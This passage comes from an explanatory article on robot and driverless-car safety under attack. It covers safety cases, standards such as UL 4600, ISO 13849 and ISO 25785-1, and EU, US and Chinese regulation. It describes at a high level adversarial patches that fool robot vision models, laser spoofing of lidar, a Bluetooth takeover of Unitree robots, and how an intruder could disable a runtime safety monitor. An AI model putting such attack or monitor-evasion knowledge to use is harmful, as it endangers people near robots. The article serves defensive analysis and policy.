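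The sensors and the safeguard both worked. A stopped car satisfies the braking cart's safety property, but it is out of service and may block a bus or an ambulance. Making the cars less cautious about cones would stop the prank but also make them more likely to drive into roadworks.

Stopping for people also makes a car easy to trap. On 10 February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, broke its windows and threw a firework inside. The fire department confirmed that fire gutted the car. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more Waymos, and the company suspended service in the area. A car might have escaped by pushing through the crowd, but that would have endangered people.

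Interference with satellite positioning has brought down drones that depend on it. In October 2018, 46 drones flying programmed paths fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour. The organisers blamed deliberate jamming of the satellite signals and put the loss at about a million Hong Kong dollars. Driverless taxis are less exposed to such interference because they also find their position by comparing lidar measurements with a stored map.

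These attacks are crude and visible, but a subtle one might not appear in the statistics. NHTSA's order covers crashes, so a poster that only makes cars brake needlessly would not normally be reported. If the poster did cause a crash, the report might describe an ordinary perception error unless an investigator thought to look for tampering.

Field data mostly measure how often systems fail without an attacker, under conditions that no tester would have invented. Even a perfect crash log can't measure resistance to attacks that nobody attempts. If nobody attacks the cars, the crash record over 271 million miles will be the same whether attacks would always work or never work.

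### Security flaws in walking robots

Some commercial robots are easier to break into than to deceive. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots receive Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. They all accepted the same built-in encryption keys and ran any commands hidden in the network name or password. Someone nearby could therefore take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within range.

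The built-in authentication check gave almost no protection because anyone who knew the shared keys could pass it. The researchers said they published their findings after Unitree stopped answering them. The company later said it had completed most of the fixes. Earlier that year, the same two researchers had found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The service could give outsiders access to the robot's cameras and controls.

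These were demonstrations by researchers, and they hurt no one. They were software break-ins, which the definition of a physical attack excludes. They still matter because Wan and colleagues' bound holds only if every command to the motors passes through the monitor. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer could switch off a monitor that runs on it, and a proof that relies on that monitor would then no longer apply.

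## Safety cases, standards and law

Before a robot works near people, somebody has to decide whether an incomplete set of proofs, trials and field records is good enough. A safety case sets out the argument for that decision. Robot standards make the decision easier by letting a manufacturer certify a simple system that can stop the machine, instead of the learned controller. This suits factory arms but not humanoids, which can fall over when they stop. Several newer rules require protection against hackers, but few clearly cover an attacker who uses a printed pattern to fool the robot's cameras.

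### Finding the hazards

A safety case starts with hazard analysis, a search for ways the system could cause harm. Traditionally, engineers list the robot's functions and ask how each could go wrong. They rate each failure by how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The rating determines how reliable the protection has to be.

Attackers complicate the rating. Past frequency says little about an attack, so a cautious engineer rates it by how difficult it is.

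A robot that follows spoken instructions has no fixed list of functions, so *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the instruction instead. If a robot has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, the paper's program looks up physical properties of the things involved, such as the child's sudden movements. It then prompts a language model for ways those properties could combine. The robot could stop abruptly to avoid the child, spilling the soup and scalding the child. The program then writes a requirement that limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

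The method expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards, and human and AI judges preferred its results to those of a language model without the lookup. The comparison measures the quality of the hazards the method found, but nobody knows how many it missed, and an attacker would look for the missed ones.

### A safety case for the cart

Safety cases have been a formal requirement in the UK nuclear industry since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also includes its assumptions and a list of the doubts that could defeat it,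 called defeaters.

The main claim in the cart's safety case could be that the cart never drives into a stationary obstacle in a particular warehouse, even if somebody changes what its camera films. The cart brakes fully when the distance reading falls to 1.95 m, which allows for worn brakes, a delay and an attack. The argument depends on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Doubt, in per cent |
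| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s² | Recorded stops, regular inspections | Oil on the floor | 1 |
| 2. The cart reacts within 0.1 s | Timing tests under full computing load | A software update that slows it down | 1 |
| 3. No attack makes a reading more than 0.5 m too high | Tests with 1,000 printed patterns | A better pattern | 20 |
| 4. If the other claims hold, braking at 1.95 m prevents a collision | Stopping-distance calculation | An effect missing from the equations | 0.1 |
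| 5. The floor is level, obstacles stay still and the cart never exceeds 2 m/s | Site rules, a speed limiter | Someone pushes a trolley into its path | 2 |

The percentages are invented, but the way they combine is general. If qᵢ is the doubt about claim i, then

largest qᵢ ≤ Pr(at least one claim is false) ≤ Σ qᵢ

whether or not the doubts are independent. Here the total doubt lies between 20 and 24.1 per cent. Perfect evidence for the other four claims would still leave it at 20 per cent.

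Claim 3 is the weakest part of the argument because attack tests can't establish the upper limit it requires. More tests would help somewhat, but changing the design would help more. Suppose the cart used a laser scanner accurate to within 0.1 m, instead of the camera, to trigger the brakes. It could then wait to brake until the scanner read 1.55 m, and claim 3 would become the claim that nobody can deceive the scanner.

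That claim also has a known defeater. In 2023, a team including researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Michigan used laser pulses to make lidars on driverless-car systems stop detecting real obstacles. The attack needs special equipment and careful aim, so the new claim is less doubtful than the old one, but the safety case should cover who could get close enough to try it.

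### When a safety case is only paperwork

A safety case can look thorough without showing that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had left more than 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

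Feakins and colleagues call such a document "paper safety". They argue that developers should build the safety case throughout design, use and retirement, so that it can change the product. They criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI because many rely mainly on tests of a finished model. Aircraft engineers test engines, but they also base the safety argument on their design decisions. For a VLA, the equivalent would be to choose sensors and plan a fallback before training, instead of testing adversarial patches on a finished robot and then looking for a safety argument.

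Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume engineers can freeze the design they have assessed, but an AI product may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. If the cart's distance network came from such a supplier, every update would require new tests for claim 3.

A safety case that covers attacks also needs experts from two professions. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. For the cart, a brake engineer can assess claim 1, but claim 3 needs someone who knows how to design attacks. If each specialist assumes the other has checked the weakest claim, it may get the least attention.

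### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components, in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component does within the larger system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component's performance and robustness.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
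4. Justify the choice of model and the way it was trained.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements inside the real system.

Each AMLAS stage produces part of a safety argument. For the cart's camera network, the second stage might set a requirement that the network never overestimates a distance by more than 0.5 m. The developers then need evidence that the network meets this requirement across the cart's operating conditions. If they leave attackers out of those conditions, they can complete every stage without testing the network against an adversarial patch.

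The York group's 2022 SACE method covers a whole autonomous system in a complex environment. Its eight stages deal with the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a safe way of operating, safety requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. The seventh stage, which covers how the machine detects that conditions have changed and what it does next, is especially useful for robots. A warehouse cart that rolls into a rainy yard should detect the change and stop, even if its distance readings are still accurate.

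UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is written mainly for self-driving vehicles. Koopman, who questioned how much Waymo's mileage could prove, was its principal author. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many topics that the developer must consider. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that could show during use that a claim is false. The cart's deceleration at each stop would be a good indicator, because a single reading of 1.2 m/s² would refute claim 1.

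UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other standards. None of the three sets a numerical threshold for sufficient evidence, so their value depends on how hard the assessor looks for defeaters. This flexibility is sensible for new technology, but it means two assessors could reach different decisions about the same robot.

### The certified safety channel

Functional-safety standards are more quantitative. They grade safety functions, which are things the machine must do to prevent injury, such as stopping when a person comes close. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses grades from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849, which covers machinery, uses grades from a to e.

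Industrial robots commonly need level d for such functions, which permits one dangerous failure every 1 to 10 million hours. At that rate, the stopping function would fail 4 to 40 times a year in a fleet of 10,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at that moment.

Under the 3/n rule, showing by trials alone that a robot fails at most once in a million hours takes three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years with one robot. Manufacturers of simple devices avoid such long trials by calculating the failure rate from known component failures and adding a second circuit in case the first breaks. Nobody can do the same for a VLA, whose failures come from what it learned. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

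Manufacturers therefore usually give the safety function to a separate channel. A certified scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm, and a certified controller slows the arm as someone approaches and cuts its motor power if the person comes too close. The learned controller controls the arm the rest of the time. This is an industrial version of the Simplex idea, and an assessor certifies only the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. Michael Bearman argues for this approach in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026).

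A patch that deceives only the VLA leaves the safety channel working. But level d describes accidental failures, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could blind the scanner.

Which standard applies depends on where the robot works. ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots to the general machinery standards (Geiger, Guadarrama-Olvera and Cheng, *Normative Safety Regulations for Collaborative Robots*, 2025). Its latest edition excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those that care for people at home. A humanoid could therefore fall under one set of standards on a production line and another in a hospital, even with the same hardware and software.

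### Why humanoids are harder

A separate channel gives people a way to approve a machine whose controller they can't verify, and this argument for it is as strong for humanoids as for arms. As with Simplex, the approval can also remain valid after updates to the learned controller.

Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid, Gene.01, that has separate safety-critical control systems and a skin that senses force and proximity. The robot's first shipyard tests are due in early 2027, so there is no field evidence yet of how well these features work.

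The main objection is that cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall. Suppose a 1.7 m humanoid takes a second to fall, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that machinery designers commonly assume. The safety channel would have to act when the person was 3.3 m away, which is the robot's height plus the distance the person walks during the fall. The robot could then run only when nobody was inside a circle of about 34 square metres around it, which defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work beside people.

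The alternative is to keep the robot balanced while it stops moving. Balancing then becomes a safety function, and if a neural network does the balancing, the designer again has to certify a learned controller. A separate, hand-designed balance controller could take over, but it would need the same kind of proof as any other fallback.

A humanoid also handles more kinds of objects than a factory arm does. A safety channel that monitors distance and force will not detect that the robot has picked up the wrong bottle, and its emergency stop may make the robot spill soup it is carrying.

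The separate channel is therefore a sound basis for approving humanoids that work behind fences or move on wheeled bases. For a walking robot in a family home, it covers only some of the hazards, and the stop itself may injure someone.

### An airworthiness case

Military aviation has a worked example of a learned controller in a certification process. In 2023, Dunlap and colleagues mapped a neural-network controller with runtime assurance to MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness handbook. The handbook lists criteria for areas from structures to software, and ways to show that an aircraft meets them.

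Such a mapping identifies which part of the system has to supply the evidence for each criterion. Many software criteria are very hard to apply to a network alone, because engineers can't trace its parameters to requirements. With runtime assurance, they can apply the strictest criteria to the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers. They still have to show that the network can't interfere with any of these.

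In a related study, Hobbs, Dunlap and colleagues analysed the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft flying in formation with a crewed one. A neural network flew the uncrewed aircraft, while runtime assurance kept it from colliding or leaving its permitted area. They examined failures of single parts and the commands passed between the ground station, the lead pilot and the uncrewed aircraft. The commands matter because even a correct one can be dangerous if it arrives late.

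By September 2023, the US military's X-62A, a modified F-16, had made 21 test flights under learned controllers and had flown mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not need to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Permission for such a test is much weaker than certification for routine use, and the flights don't show how the aircraft would cope if an attacker deceived its sensors.

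### Standards still in preparation

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international safety standard for balancing industrial robots. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO, and had reached committee consultation by June 2026. Members still have to vote on later drafts before ISO can publish it. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a September 2026 guide that found none of five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published. One of them, the new edition of ISO 13482, was awaiting final approval.

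ISO limits the draft to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It doesn't cover robots that a person steers continuously, or hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots for a particular task. The draft addresses misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but its published scope doesn't mention attackers.

Existing standards fill few of the gaps. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, finds that ISO 13482 covers humanoids only outside industry, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks doesn't cover them. The institute concludes that humanoids might count as mobile robots under the US standard R15.08, although that standard's drafters did not have them in mind.

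In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether existing functional-safety methods are enough, enough with extra measures, or not enough. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is separate and can't affect one. A VLA behind a certified channel belongs in the second group only if it really can't affect that channel. The report only gives guidance. A follow-up that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025.

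In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work with them, but not for more autonomous ones. EASA asks applicants to provide evidence about data, training and verification, much as under AMLAS, and to identify security threats that machine learning introduces. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. An amendment to EU law from July 2026 obliges the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

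### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It will cover nearly all robots sold for work in the EU, apart from those covered by separate laws, such as road vehicles and aircraft. Two of its provisions deal directly with attacks.

The provision on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional changes, and to keep evidence of interference. It also covers connected devices. It addresses problems like the security flaw in Unitree's robots, which let a nearby stranger take control over Bluetooth. An attack using a poster is different because it changes neither the software nor any stored data.

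The provision on control systems is broader. It requires control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An adversarial patch plausibly fits this description, since researchers have published many working examples. What counts as foreseeable is still uncertain, and no court has ruled on it yet.

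The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. A VLA that only moves the arm probably doesn't need this assessment if a separate channel performs the safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical incentive to keep the VLA separate from the safety channel. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* describes the regulation as a "limited and conservative" response to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a robotics law.

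The AI Act was due to add stricter duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model err. This is the clearest legal requirement in Europe for resistance to adversarial patches. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of these duties in July 2026. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

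EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as a reorganisation that spares manufacturers a second assessment, and notes that the existing safety requirements remain fully in force. Ståhl and Romani, writing for European trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), object that nobody knows how completely the AI duties will carry over in the transfer. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why.

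The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, so machinery loses no time compared with other products. But the content of machinery's requirements is less certain than before. Until the Commission adopts standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, and few of those exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, which doesn't cover how to test a robot against an adversarial patch.

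The transfer also covers logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. If the Commission keeps these duties intact, investigators will be more likely to recognise an attack that looks like an ordinary perception error.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general law requiring robots to pass a safety assessment before sale. The federal workplace regulator has no standard specific to robots, although employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Many companies follow R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of R15.06 adopts the new international text. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal rules, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation.

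Robot makers are trying to keep the rules voluntary. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, head of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, has urged US politicians to rely on industry-led standards. Industry engineers know these machines best, but their employers gain from lenient requirements.

China's first six national standards specifically for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and are recommended, not compulsory, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that under these standards a robot should move no faster than 0.5 m/s near people, update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second, and succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm.

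The speed limit helps against attacks as well as accidents. At 0.5 m/s, the braking cart would need 6 cm to stop instead of 1 m, whatever caused it to approach. The grasping requirement is much less informative about attacks. In the texture experiments, even the VLA most reliable with ordinary objects failed in most runs with adversarial textures.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots and gave the public until 9 December to comment (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). Their subjects include mechanical and electrical safety, cryptography and data recording. An earlier draft plan called for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*).

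### Which attackers the rules cover

Robot safety rules now routinely cover cybersecurity. Before ISO 10218 was revised, an expert quoted in the magazine The Agility Effect said the new version would require a security assessment and, if necessary, protective measures. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited software vulnerabilities since September 2026, and its main security duties start in December 2027. These rules deal mostly with people who break into a robot's software or communications.

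| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Deliberate attack | Physical attack, such as a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Cybersecurity where it affects safety | No specific test |
| ISO 25785-1 | Unpublished | Not mentioned in its scope | Not mentioned in its scope |
| UL 4600 | Published | Security plan required | Depends on the developer's hazard analysis |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Required | Probably covered, but without an agreed test |
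| AI Act requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Required by the AI Act | Adversarial inputs named in the AI Act |
| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposed | Cryptography planned | Not among the announced subjects |

Research on humanoids has a similar imbalance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. An adversarial patch is a problem for both physical safety and cybersecurity, since an attacker uses it to cause a physical accident.

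Physical attacks could be overlooked under prEN 50742, the European standard that manufacturers would use to show protection against corruption. INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, wrote in 2025 that the standard should be compatible with existing IT-security standards and apply to products from cordless screwdrivers to safety components. A test suitable for a screwdriver is unlikely to include printed adversarial patches. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If regulators accept an IT-security test as sufficient evidence of protection against malicious attempts, a camera-controlled robot could go on sale without being tested against adversarial patterns.
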